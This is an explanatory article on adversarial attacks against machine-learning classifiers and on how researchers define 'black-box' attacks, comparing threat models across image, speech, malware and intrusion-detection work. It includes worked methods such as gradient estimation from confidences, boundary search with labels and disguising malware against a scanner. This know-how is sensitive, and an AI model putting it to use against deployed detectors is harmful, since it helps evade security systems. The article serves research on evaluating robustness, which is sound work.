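# What makes an adversarial attack black-box, and how hidden assumptions about the target are found

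## Adversarial attacks, target systems and kinds of access

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system give a wrong answer by tampering with its input. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and it usually differs only slightly from an ordinary one. For example, a photograph of a panda with faint noise added may look unchanged to a person, while an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes) labels it as another animal. Researchers call an attack black-box when the attacker builds it without seeing inside the target, for instance by sending pictures to a commercial service and looking at the labels it returns. They disagree about how much such an attacker may know beforehand, and some published attacks rely on details of the target that an outsider would have trouble getting.

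*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in a study of image classifiers built from neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose constants, the weights, come from training on labelled examples. Szegedy and colleagues found barely visible changes that made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a whole set of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Attacks on simpler models are older. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early cases to 1988 and describes work from 2004 on fooling spam filters.

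### Goals, sizes of change and threat models

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance, which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) point out is strictly harder in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. In some settings, only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless.

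A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, so the size of a change to it can be calculated. For example, a picture might have three grey pixels with brightness 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing them to 0.53, 0.16 and 0.80 gives differences of 0.03, −0.04 and 0. The L2 norm of the change is its straight-line length, √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05. The L-infinity norm is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign, which here is 0.04, or about ten of the 256 brightness levels in a common image file.

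If the attacker changes all three pixels by 0.04, the L-infinity norm stays at 0.04 and the L2 norm rises to about 0.07. A real colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing each by 0.04 gives an L2 norm of about 15.5, while the L-infinity norm is still 0.04. A reported limit on the size of a change, usually written ε, therefore means little unless the reader knows which norm it refers to.

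Researchers still usually define adversarial examples by the small norm of the perturbation, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), but they do so for convenience. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend them because they are precise enough to test. For example, an attacker can change a malicious program a great deal as long as it still does its damage. Real attackers can also use much cruder methods than researchers do. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which investigators found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that had left the detector's image classifier uncertain. The attackers had made these mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images.

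Researchers set out such conditions in a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test a security claim without one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives a recent example. The attacker tries to make the network output any wrong label, while keeping the change to the input within a limit on its L2 or L-infinity norm. The attacker can submit inputs to an online interface that returns only the most likely label, but has no access to the network's design, weights, gradients or output probabilities.

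The attacker in *GuidedRay* (2026) has the same access but a targeted goal, and starts with at least one picture that the system already places in the desired class. That picture is prior knowledge, meaning anything the attacker holds about the target before contacting it. The paper states this requirement in its threat model, so a reader can judge how easily a real attacker would get such a picture. An attack has a hidden assumption when it needs knowledge or access that its threat model leaves out.

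### One photograph through the target pipeline

Suppose a company runs an ordinary photo-labelling service on the web. A user uploads a 1024×1024-pixel picture of a beagle and gets back a label. The target pipeline is everything between the upload and the label.

| Step | What happens to the photograph | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| File | The user uploads a compressed JPEG file | Everything, since the outsider supplies the file |
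| Decoding | Software unpacks the file into 1024 × 1024 pixels with three colour values each: 3,145,728 numbers | Which file formats the service accepts, but not which decoder it runs |
| Resizing | The service shrinks the picture to 224 × 224 pixels: 150,528 numbers | Nothing directly |
| Network | The network combines those numbers with its weights | Nothing directly |
| Confidences | The network produces one number per class, such as 0.91 for "beagle" and 0.05 for "basset" | All of them, a few or none, depending on the service |
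| Label | A decision rule picks the class with the highest confidence | The label |

Resizing is an example of preprocessing, the fixed operations that a system applies to an input before the model receives it. In other fields, the corresponding stage may be feature extraction, in which software turns a raw object, such as a program file, into a list of measurements for the model. A query consists of sending one photograph and receiving one answer. An outsider who can only make queries has oracle access.

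Real services differ in the last two rows of the table. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues found that Clarifai's detector of indecent images returned a probability. Google Cloud Vision gave scores for a varying number of top classes, and the scores did not add up to one. Google Photos attached labels with no scores. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) described an attack on Google Cloud Vision by researchers who knew nothing about its models and had only a partial idea of which labels it could return.

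Threat models tend to be vague about the middle rows. *GuidedRay* defines the target as a function of n numbers, where n is the "input dimension". For the photo service, n could be 3,145,728 or 150,528, depending on whether the input is the picture the user uploads or the picture the network receives. An experimenter attacking a bare network on a laptop doesn't have to choose, because the two pictures are the same. Carlini and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that researchers studying adversarial examples commonly assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can set the model's input features directly. A customer of the photo service cannot do that. A well-read customer might guess that the network takes pictures 224 pixels wide, since many public networks do, but would still not know how the service shrinks the upload, which matters to some attacks.

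### Attacking with gradients, and without them

An attacker who has the network's weights can calculate how to change the picture to increase the loss, which training reduces. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number in the picture, the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases.

Suppose that for the three-pixel picture the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and that the attacker may move each pixel by at most 0.04. The best move is to brighten the first and third pixels by 0.04 and darken the second by the same amount. The loss then grows by roughly 0.04 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.14. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who write the change as

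η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights, J the loss and ε the limit on the L-infinity norm.

The same work offers a reason why such small changes suffice. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, a change of this kind shifts the output by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The shift grows with n while the L-infinity norm stays the same, so invisible changes to 150,528 numbers can add up to a large effect. Random noise has no such effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues found that their handwritten-digit classifiers failed on every adversarial example built for them, yet still got about half the digits right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them.

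Stronger attacks take many small gradient steps instead of one. All of them need the network's weights, because the standard way to compute a gradient works backwards through every layer. A customer of the photo service does not have the weights, so they cannot compute the gradient this way.

One way around this is to query the target. The attacker alters the photograph slightly, submits it and checks how the confidence in "beagle" changes, which gives the slope in one direction. Enough of these queries yield an estimate of the gradient. Testing each of the 3,145,728 numbers in the uploaded picture separately would take more than three million queries for a single step, so practical methods change many numbers at once. Attacks that use the returned confidences are called score-based. If the service returns only a label, the attacker has to search for the places where the label changes, and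 the attack is called decision-based or hard-label.

The other way is to use a surrogate model, a network that the attacker controls and can differentiate. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on the surrogate and submits them to the target. This can work because different networks trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, though how often varies widely. When Szegedy and colleagues passed adversarial examples between pairs of small digit classifiers, the error rate on the receiving model ranged from 2% to 87%. The attacker can prepare the attack without contacting the target, and the threat model in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) allows no queries at that stage.

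Attackers can also combine the two approaches. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent synthetic images to a classifier that the online service MetaMind had trained and hosted for them, and used the returned labels to train a surrogate. MetaMind's classifier then mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples they had built using the surrogate.

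### Where the term comes from

Engineers have used "black box" since the 1940s for a device they study through its inputs and outputs. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby developed the idea into a general theory of systems that an observer cannot fully inspect. Attack research took its vocabulary more directly from software testing and cryptography, which use "black box" in slightly different senses.

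NIST's glossary gives two definitions of *black box testing*. The first is a test that examines what an application does without looking at its internal structure, and the second is a test that assumes no knowledge of that structure. A programmer who tests her own code through its public interface meets only the first definition, because she knows the code and may choose her test inputs accordingly. The glossary's entry for *White Box Testing* describes the contrasting case, in which the tester has explicit and substantial knowledge of the internals.

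In cryptography, a black-box attacker can ask for messages to be encrypted or decrypted and see the results. Cryptographers call whatever answers these requests an oracle, and Papernot and colleagues borrowed the term for their labels-only attack. But cryptographers also follow Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, so an attacker querying an encryption oracle ordinarily knows the full algorithm. By that convention, a black-box attacker could know about the photo service's resizing, which the testing definition that assumes no knowledge would rule out. Some machine learning usage is broader still. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the black-box attacker may even use the classifier's gradients and lacks only knowledge of the defence.

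### What depends on the label

Authors often use the label "black-box" to support a claim about real danger. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they go through interfaces open to any normal user. That reasoning holds for an attack that needs only photographs and labels. If the attack also needs the service's exact resizing method, the danger comes from a smaller group: employees, people with access to internal documents, and anyone who has worked out the method from the service's answers.

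How an attack is labelled also affects which other attacks it can fairly be compared with. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on one public image classifier with the same L-infinity limit of 0.05, but varied which outputs the attacker could see. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker saw the probabilities of all classes, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone. Success rates fell less steeply, from 99.2% to 93.6% and then 90% (the last on 100 images, the others on 1,000). A score-based method can therefore look over 200 times as efficient as a hard-label one because the target returns more information. Prior knowledge can also skew a comparison, and it is harder to spot because it doesn't appear in the query count.

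If the photo company adds a defence and reports that black-box attacks now fail, the network may have become more robust, or the attackers may not have known about the defence. Carlini and colleagues advise testing against an attacker who knows everything except a small secret that the defender can easily replace, such as a fresh random number. A defence that survives this attacker should also survive less informed ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

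They still recommend black-box attacks as a diagnostic for gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. An attack without gradients should normally do worse than one with them, so if it does better, the gradients were probably misleading. This inference assumes that the black-box attack had less information, and it is weaker if that attack used knowledge of the preprocessing that the gradient attack lacked.

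## Competing definitions of a black-box attack

Whether a black-box attack used less information than a gradient attack depends on what the attacker was allowed to know. Under almost all definitions, the attacker cannot read the target's weights. The definitions differ on whether the attacker may know the training data, the type of network, the preprocessing, or the list of features, and even on whether the attacker may send queries.

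One case shows how the definitions differ. A malware author wants a company's scanner to pass her Windows program as harmless. She can upload files and get back a label for each, "malicious" or "harmless". She doesn't know what kind of model the scanner uses, what its weights are or which files the company trained it on. She does have the feature list, which is the set of measurements the scanner takes from every file, such as its size and which of 1,000 Windows functions it calls.

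### No knowledge of the model

Carlini and colleagues describe black-box access as having no knowledge of the model, but they allow for degrees. The attacker may have a limited number of queries, may see probabilities or only the predicted class, and may even have the training data. Whether the malware author fits this description depends on whether "the model" means the whole scanner, a good part of which she knows, or just the function that turns measurements into a label, for which she knows only the inputs. Carlini and colleagues had little need to settle this, since their advice concerns white-box tests. They note that a malware detector's features can be difficult to reverse-engineer, but they discuss this under the attacker's capabilities rather than her knowledge.

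Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) word the definition of a black-box attack in two ways in the NIST taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In their general classification, a black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the machine-learning system. She may be able to query the model but has no other information about how it was trained. They place a range of grey-box attackers between this attacker and the white-box one. One might know the architecture (the layout of the network's layers) but not the weights. Another might have data resembling the training data and know the feature representation. They note that assuming knowledge of the feature representation matters in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where feature extraction usually comes before the model. The malware author is a grey-box attacker under this classification.

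In its part on black-box evasion, the same taxonomy requires only that the attacker has no prior knowledge of the model's architecture or training data. The malware author meets that condition, so a researcher could cite the 2025 edition to support either classification.

The glossary in NIST's taxonomy has no entry for a black-box attack, but it defines a related capability, *query access*, as the ability to send queries to a trained machine-learning model and obtain predictions or generations. This usefully separates what an attacker can do from what she already knows. But the definition refers only to a trained model, and the malware author sends files to a scanner, which has other components too.

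Definitions of white-box also differ. Carlini and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they have the full model and all its weights but not the training data, while Vassilev and colleagues call the same attacker grey-box.

### Definitions that list the components

Some authors avoid the vagueness of "the model" by listing what there is to know. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the attacker's knowledge as a tuple, an ordered list with four entries:

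κ = (D, X, f, w).

Here D is the training data, X the feature set, f the learning algorithm together with the quantity it minimises in training, and w the parameters that result. A white-box attacker has all four. Their black-box attacker has

κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ),

where a hat marks a substitute. She collects her own data D̂, ideally from the same source as the target's, chooses her own kind of model f̂, and trains it to get parameters ŵ. X has no hat, because she knows the target's feature set exactly. She also has no query access, which Demontis and colleagues consider the most realistic setting. That leaves her with a transfer attack.

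For images, X is the pixels, as in earlier work on black-box attacks. In the Android malware experiments, X is a list of program properties that the detector's designers selected. Anyone can know that an image is made of pixels, but a software company may never have published its list of properties. The definition allows a malware author to know this list, but she does not count as a black-box attacker because she can see the scanner's answers.

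Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, needed a finer list because they were surveying attacks on speech recognition and speaker identification. Image classifiers nearly always take in raw pixels, they point out, while speech systems usually first pass the sound through processing steps that engineers designed by hand. They divide what an attacker might know into five components:

- the task, such as transcribing English, and the data used for training;
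- preprocessing, which includes noise reduction and the removal of high frequencies;
- feature extraction, which turns the sound into measurements of its frequencies;
- inference, meaning the network, with its architecture and weights;
- decoding, which turns the network's probabilities for individual characters into readable text.

A white-box attacker knows all five, a grey-box attacker knows some of them, and a black-box attacker knows only the task. Abdullah and colleagues add a "no-box" attacker, who knows none of the five. They record the number of queries and the type of output separately, so their labels describe only what the attacker knows. If we applied this scheme for speech to malware, the malware author would be grey-box, because she knows about feature extraction.

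For simplicity, Abdullah and colleagues treat any information about a component as knowledge of the whole component. Oddly, someone who had merely heard that the scanner measures file size would then count as knowing its entire feature list. Taken literally, the rule also means that a black-box attacker who knows a system transcribes English knows the recordings it learned from, because the task component includes the training data. Their own example suggests that she knows only that the system learned from English speech.

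The scheme also makes the label depend on what the target's owner has published. Its example of a grey-box target is Microsoft's Azure speaker recognition service, because information about the service's feature extraction was public. Its examples of black-box targets are Google's speech interface, Alexa and Siri. In 2020, an attacker with no inside help could therefore count as grey-box against Azure and black-box against Alexa.

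### Features as the dividing line

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, draw the line at the features explicitly. A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and raises an alert when something looks like an attack. Their basic definition is a familiar one, in which the attacker knows nothing of the model's internals. But they observe that many papers claim to present black-box attacks while assuming knowledge of the target's feature set, its feature extractor or the transformations it applies to the features. In their view, an attack that relies on such detailed knowledge "no longer qualifies as black-box".

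Their reason is that an attacker alters packets, while the model receives only measurements computed from them. A change to a packet is useless unless it still affects a feature the model uses after extraction and preprocessing. Different systems use different features, so an attacker without this information doesn't know what to change or how.

In the same passage, elShehaby and Matrawy accept that even a black-box attack in this field needs some knowledge of preprocessing and features. The attacker has very few options, because she needs this knowledge to choose useful changes but is no longer black-box if she has it in detail. She could make random changes, which they describe as giving inconsistent results, or guess some of the features from datasets that are popular in research. They are more lenient about data than about features. They still count an attacker as black-box if she trains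 a surrogate on data with the same distribution as the target's, whereas Vassilev and colleagues mention similar data and knowledge of the features together as common grey-box assumptions.

In their survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) similarly define a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the target model except its output. They list features, along with architecture and weights, among the things a white-box attacker knows, and say that a black-box attacker cannot know how the detector turns a file into numbers. They note in a footnote that researchers disagree on whether an attack is still black-box when the target returns a probability along with the label.

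### The same words for different attackers

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) present a defence that combines the answers of many image classifiers, each of which receives the picture after a different transformation, such as a rotation or a shift. They first test it against a "zero-knowledge" attacker, a term that refers only to knowledge of the defence. This attacker does not know that a defence exists, but has the exact architecture and parameters of the undefended model, and so can compute gradients on it. Carlini and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that there is no justification for studying an attacker unaware of the defence, and that resisting one is a bare minimum.

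The black-box attacker in *ATHENA* knows that some defence is in place and has part of the training data without the correct labels. For the transfer experiment, Meng and colleagues also gave this attacker the original target model's exact architecture, optimisation strategy and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). The attacker then trained surrogate models on 1,000 to 5,000 images that the target had labelled. Meng and colleagues call this the strongest possible black-box attack, but Vassilev and colleagues classify an attacker who knows the architecture as grey-box.

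Giving the attacker this much knowledge makes sense in a paper about a defence. Meng and colleagues found that their defence reduced the rate at which adversarial examples transferred by about 26% on average, and they expected it to do even better against an attacker who did not know the architecture. In a paper that presents an attack, the same assumption can make the attack look more powerful than any outsider could manage.

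"Strict" is another word with an unexpected meaning. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, divide black-box attackers into three kinds according to how they get their information:

- A non-adaptive attacker has access to the distribution of the training data and trains a local model on samples from it.
- An adaptive attacker knows nothing about the training process but queries the target with inputs of her own choosing.
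- A strict attacker has a collection of inputs and the target's answers to them, but cannot change the inputs to see what happens.

Chakraborty and colleagues compare the last two to attacks on ciphers. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the messages to be encrypted, while in a known-plaintext attack she only has some messages and their encrypted versions. "Strict" here means only that she doesn't control the inputs; she may or may not know the feature list.

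"No-box" is just as easy to misread. Abdullah and colleagues use it for an attacker with no knowledge of the target, but a reader could reasonably take it to mean an attacker who cannot send queries. Demontis and colleagues call that second kind of attacker black-box.

### Verdicts on the malware author

The table applies each definition to the attacker who sees only labels but knows the feature list.

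| Definition | What a black-box attacker may have | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | No knowledge of the model; access may vary | Unclear: depends on whether the features belong to "the model" |
| Demontis and colleagues | The exact feature set, but no queries | Her knowledge fits; her queries do not |
| Abdullah and colleagues | Knowledge of the task only | Grey-box |
| elShehaby and Matrawy | No detailed knowledge of features or their extraction | Not black-box |
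| Vassilev and colleagues, general classification | Minimal or no knowledge of the system | Grey-box |
| Vassilev and colleagues, on evasion | No prior knowledge of architecture or training data | Black-box |
| Ling and colleagues | Nothing but the model's output | Grey-box |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, adaptive attacker | Queries, but no information about the training process | Unclear: they do not mention features |

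Only one of the eight definitions in the table clearly counts an attacker who knows the target's features as black-box. The definitions written for speech, network traffic and Windows malware all exclude her. The more lenient or unclear definitions come from general works, or from authors who were thinking of pixels when they allowed the attacker to know the features.

### Should knowledge of the features disqualify an attack?

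The argument for a strict definition has two premises. First, information about features and preprocessing is often secret, so most people cannot carry out an attack that needs it. Second, much of such an attack's success depends on this information, so its results are weak evidence of what an attacker without the information could achieve.

The first premise is true of only some targets. Ling and colleagues list twelve families of features used to detect Windows malware, from raw bytes to records of network activity, and a detector may combine several of them. An outsider has no obvious way to tell which ones a particular product uses, but companies sometimes publish such details, as the Azure example shows. Because secrecy varies by target and can change over time, authors should check whether these details are secret before assuming either way.

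A rough calculation shows how the second premise could hold for the malware author. Suppose Windows offers 20,000 functions, the scanner checks for 1,000 of them, and she can disguise her program only by adding calls to functions it doesn't need. If she has the feature list, she can choose only functions that the scanner checks for. Without the list, only one in 20 of her additions would be on it on average, so she would have to add about 1,000 functions at random to include 50 that count. The labels help her little, because the scanner returns "malicious" both when an added function isn't on the list and when it is but has too small an effect.

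Knowing which features a photo classifier uses gives an attacker almost no advantage if the classifier takes raw pixels, since every pixel is a feature. So whether the second premise holds also depends on the case. Authors can test it by running the attack again without the knowledge, or with a plausible but wrong feature list. If the success rate hardly changes, the attack did not depend much on the knowledge.

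Defenders of a permissive definition reply that every attacker knows at least the target's task, or she would not be attacking it. This premise holds up well even in the case that Abdullah and colleagues constructed to show an attacker with no knowledge. Their no-box attacker wants to defeat a telephone surveillance system that she cannot access, but she knows its task, which is to record and transcribe her calls. Somebody could alter inputs until an unknown machine changed its answer, but without knowing its task they could not tell whether the new answer was wrong.

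The premise shows that "no knowledge at all" is an unworkable standard, but it does not follow that knowing the feature list is as harmless as knowing the task. To reach that conclusion, the permissive side also has to claim that ordinary outsiders know the feature list, which is reasonable when the features are pixels but doubtful for a commercial malware scanner.

A better argument for a permissive definition starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, which Carlini and colleagues apply even in a black-box threat model. They say a secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by sending queries. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to the network's outputs, which an attacker can recover by subtracting the output she expected from the one she saw. A feature list is hard to replace, because the company would have to alter its extraction software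 and retrain the model. Attackers may well be able to extract it through queries too. The company should therefore test its scanner against people who have the list.

But this is advice about what a defender should prepare for, not evidence that a typical attacker has the list today. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone testing a defence should assume the attacker has any information they might plausibly have, while someone claiming that an attack threatens a real product should assume only what real attackers can get. The strict definitions are the better guide for the second purpose. Because "black-box" is used for both, authors also need to state what their attacker knew.

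### An exact formulation

None of these authors offers the following definition, but it separates the questions that theirs run together. An attack is an algorithm A that turns an original input z into an altered input z′:

z′ = A^F(z, S, r).

S is the prior knowledge that the authors declare, and r is any random numbers the algorithm uses. The superscript F means that A has only oracle access to the target, F.

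F needs a stated boundary, meaning that the authors specify what goes in and what comes out. For the malware scanner, the full function is

F(z) = h(f(φ(z))),

where φ turns a file into measurements, f turns the measurements into a score and h turns the score into a label. An author could also draw the boundary around f and h alone. The attacker would then submit lists of measurements, which no customer of the scanner can do. "Oracle access" describes both arrangements equally well, so it means little until the authors say where the boundary lies. The same goes for the output. If an attack uses the scanner's response time, the time is part of the answer and the authors should say so.

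Two separate requirements follow from this definition.

**During the run, F affects the attack only through its answers.** The algorithm's first query can depend only on z, S and r. Each later query, and the final output z′, can depend only on those and the answers so far. So if the target is replaced with another that gives the same answer to every query the attack makes, and z, S and r are unchanged, the attack will make the same queries and produce the same z′. If it produces a different z′, information must have reached it by some other route.

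For example, suppose two scanners check a file for two properties, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first scanner flags a file when x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 3, and the second when 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3. Each condition holds only if the file has both properties, so the scanners give identical answers for every file. An attack that reads the weights and targets the property with the largest weight would remove the second property to fool the first scanner, and the first property to fool the second scanner. An attack that uses only the scanners' answers has to treat them alike.

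**Before the run, the authors use nothing about F beyond S.** This covers the attack's inputs and its code, including constants, step sizes, the choice of surrogate and any stored examples. The authors would have written the same algorithm for any other target that fitted S equally well. The attack doesn't have to succeed against every such target, but S has to contain everything specific to this target that went into the design.

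Cryptographers have a precise notion of "no more than input-output access" that helps clarify the first requirement. A black-box obfuscator would scramble a program's code so that anyone holding it could efficiently learn only what they could learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. Cryptographers have proved that no obfuscator can do this for all programs.

The proof uses two programs built around two long secret strings, α and β. The first program outputs β when its input is α, and zeros otherwise. The second takes a program as input and checks whether that program turns α into β. Someone who can only query the two programs has an exponentially small chance of guessing α, so they cannot tell the first program from one that always outputs zeros. But anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can run the second program on the first and find out at once.

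Having a target's software can therefore reveal more than querying it, even if its owner has obfuscated the code. A malware author who downloads a scanner and reverse-engineers it has gone beyond oracle access, unless she declares what she found as part of S. The definition of obfuscation doesn't address the second requirement, because it compares two ways of examining a program and leaves out what the person knew beforehand.

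### Meeting one requirement and failing the other

Suppose a researcher has a copy of the scanner's weights. He uses them to compute a disguised version of a malicious program, which he stores inside a short script. When the script runs, it prints the stored file without sending any queries. The script meets the first requirement, since it would print the same file whatever the target was, but it fails the second because the stored file depends on weights that are missing from S. A script that contains the scanner's feature list, or a photo service's exact resizing method, can break the second requirement in the same way, and this is harder to notice because the script looks much more like an ordinary attack.

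The reverse can happen in a laboratory where the attack and the target run inside the same program. A second researcher declares only the task as prior knowledge and writes a general search over possible changes to a file. To save queries, her code calls the scanner's own extractor φ after each change and discards the change if no measurement is different. She used no knowledge of this scanner beforehand, so she meets the second requirement. But during the run her algorithm receives the output of φ, when it is supposed to receive only a label from F. Her query count looks low because it omits the calls to φ, which supplied most of what the algorithm learned from the target.

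The first researcher could correct his description by adding the weights to S. His attack would then meet both requirements, but nobody would call it black-box. The requirements establish only that a paper has described the attacker's knowledge and access correctly. The published definitions disagree about how much S may contain before an attack stops being black-box. For the malware author, S consists of the task and the feature list, and F takes a file and returns a label. If she declares both, elShehaby and Matrawy can still refuse to call her attack black-box, but they will be judging it by what she actually knew.

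Under the second requirement, an attacker who guesses the feature list from popular research datasets has used no knowledge of the target, provided that she would have made the same guess about any similar scanner. But if a researcher tries five guesses on the target and reports only the attack built on the best one, his choice depended on the target's answers, so the queries he used on the other four should also be counted. Similarly, if he chose a step size after 50 trial runs against the target, the queries from those runs should be counted.

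## What the target's answers reveal and how many queries are counted

An attacker with oracle access learns about the target only from its answers, so what she can learn depends on how detailed the answers are and how many she gets. Papers that use the label "black-box" differ widely on both. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, examined 164 attacks on image classifiers from 2014 to 2023. They searched the main security, machine-learning and computer-vision conferences for terms such as "black-box" and "query", then followed citations in both directions. Earlier surveys had grouped attacks by method. Suya and colleagues grouped them by what the attacker has, along four dimensions:

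- query access, meaning whether she can query the target before submitting her final adversarial example;
- feedback, meaning how much of the target's output she sees after each query;
- the quality of her data, meaning how closely it resembles the target's training data;
- the quantity of her data, meaning whether she has enough to train a useful model.

The two data dimensions matter mainly to attackers who use surrogate models.

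A customer of the photo service has query access, but she may face a rate limit, a fee for each query or the risk of attracting attention. In the survey's clearest example of unlimited access, the attacker has the target on her own computer, inside a secure enclave that runs the model but hides its weights. An attacker who can reach the target only through a victim, for instance by sending malware to a company whose scanner she cannot use, gets no practice queries.

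Query access can be a demanding assumption. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, attacked classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a US ballot is blank or filled. Their attacker cannot see the weights or the architecture but can query the classifier and has access to a compromised ballot printer. Few people could feed trial ballots into a voting system, so this query access is much harder to get than access to a public photo service, which anyone can query.

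Suya and colleagues divide feedback into three levels. At the hard-label level, the photo service returns only "beagle". At the top-k level, it also returns confidences for the k most likely classes, such as 0.91 for "beagle" and 0.05 for "basset" when k is 2. At the third level, it returns the complete confidence vector, which has a confidence for every class. For a ballot classifier with two classes, the top confidence determines the complete vector, because the two probabilities add up to one.

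### Estimating a gradient from confidences

Suppose the attacker sees the confidence in "beagle" and wants to lower it. Write S(x) for the confidence that the service returns for picture x. The attacker can estimate how S responds to the number in position i by raising and lowering that number by a small amount h:

ĝᵢ = [S(x + h·eᵢ) − S(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

Here eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Mathematicians call this a finite difference.

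Take a picture with two grey pixels, (0.50, 0.20), for which the service returns 0.910. With h = 0.01, the attacker sends four queries:

| Picture submitted | Confidence in "beagle" |
|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.20) | 0.904 |
| (0.49, 0.20) | 0.916 |
| (0.50, 0.21) | 0.913 |
| (0.50, 0.19) | 0.907 |

The estimate for the first pixel is (0.904 − 0.916)/0.02 = −0.6, and for the second it is (0.913 − 0.907)/0.02 = 0.3. To lower the confidence, she should brighten the first pixel and darken the second. If she may change each by at most 0.04, she submits (0.54, 0.16) and expects the confidence to fall by about 0.04 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.036. Real attacks take smaller steps and estimate the gradient again after each one.

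Two queries for every number are far too many for a real photograph. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which targets software that reads text from images, uses a cheaper method. It changes all the numbers at once along q random directions u₁, …, u_q:

ĝ = (1/q) Σⱼ [S(x + h·uⱼ) − S(x − h·uⱼ)] / 2h · uⱼ.

A step now takes 2q queries, however large the picture is. In the two-pixel example, the slope is −0.3 in the direction (1, 1) and −0.9 in the direction (1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives (−0.6, 0.3), the same answer as before. But if the attacker had tried only (1, 1), she would have got (−0.3, −0.3) and wrongly brightened the second pixel.

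Practical attacks use far fewer directions than the picture has numbers, so their estimates of the gradient are rough. With 50 random directions and 150,528 numbers, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about 0.02, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The attacker can still make progress because the error is mostly at right angles to the gradient, where it has little effect on the confidence.

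Other score-based attacks don't estimate a gradient. The Square attack, which Acharya and colleagues also tested, repaints a randomly chosen square of the picture and keeps the change if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds.

Both approaches need confidences that are precise enough to show the effect of small changes. If the photo service rounded to two decimal places, the attacker would see 0.90 and 0.92 for the first pixel and 0.91 twice for the second. She would calculate a gradient of (−1, 0) and conclude that the second pixel had no effect. A researcher who reads unrounded numbers from a network running on a laptop would not have this problem.

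### Finding and following the boundary with labels

A decision-based attack usually starts from a picture that already has a wrong label and brings it closer to the original. Suppose the original is again (0.50, 0.20), labelled "beagle", and the attacker also has the picture (0.90, 0.60), which the service labels "cat". The label changes somewhere on the straight line between them.

She finds that point by binary search. She submits the midpoint, (0.70, 0.40), and gets "beagle", so the label must change in the half nearer the cat. She then submits the point three quarters of the way along and gets "cat". Each query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of its initial length. She finds the boundary at (0.78, 0.48), an L2 distance of 0.40 from the original.

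Next she needs to know which way the boundary runs. She makes tiny changes to the boundary picture and records the labels. Brightening the first pixel gives "cat" and darkening it gives "beagle", while the second pixel has the opposite effect. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, give a formula for combining such answers. Leaving out preprocessing, it is

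ĝ = (1/B) Σ_b φ(x + α·u_b) · u_b,

where B is the number of trial changes, u_b is the direction of each change and α is its size. The value of φ is +1 if the picture gets the label the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't. Her four trials give (0.5, −0.5), so she should brighten the first pixel and darken the second.

She changes each pixel by 0.2, to reach (0.98, 0.28), and runs another binary search from there towards the original. Suppose the service switches to "cat" when twice the increase in the first pixel, minus the increase in the second, reaches 0.28. The search ends near (0.65, 0.23), which is 0.15 from the original, while the nearest possible adversarial example is 0.13 away. She missed it because she learned from the labels the direction of each pixel's effect, but not that the first pixel matters twice as much.

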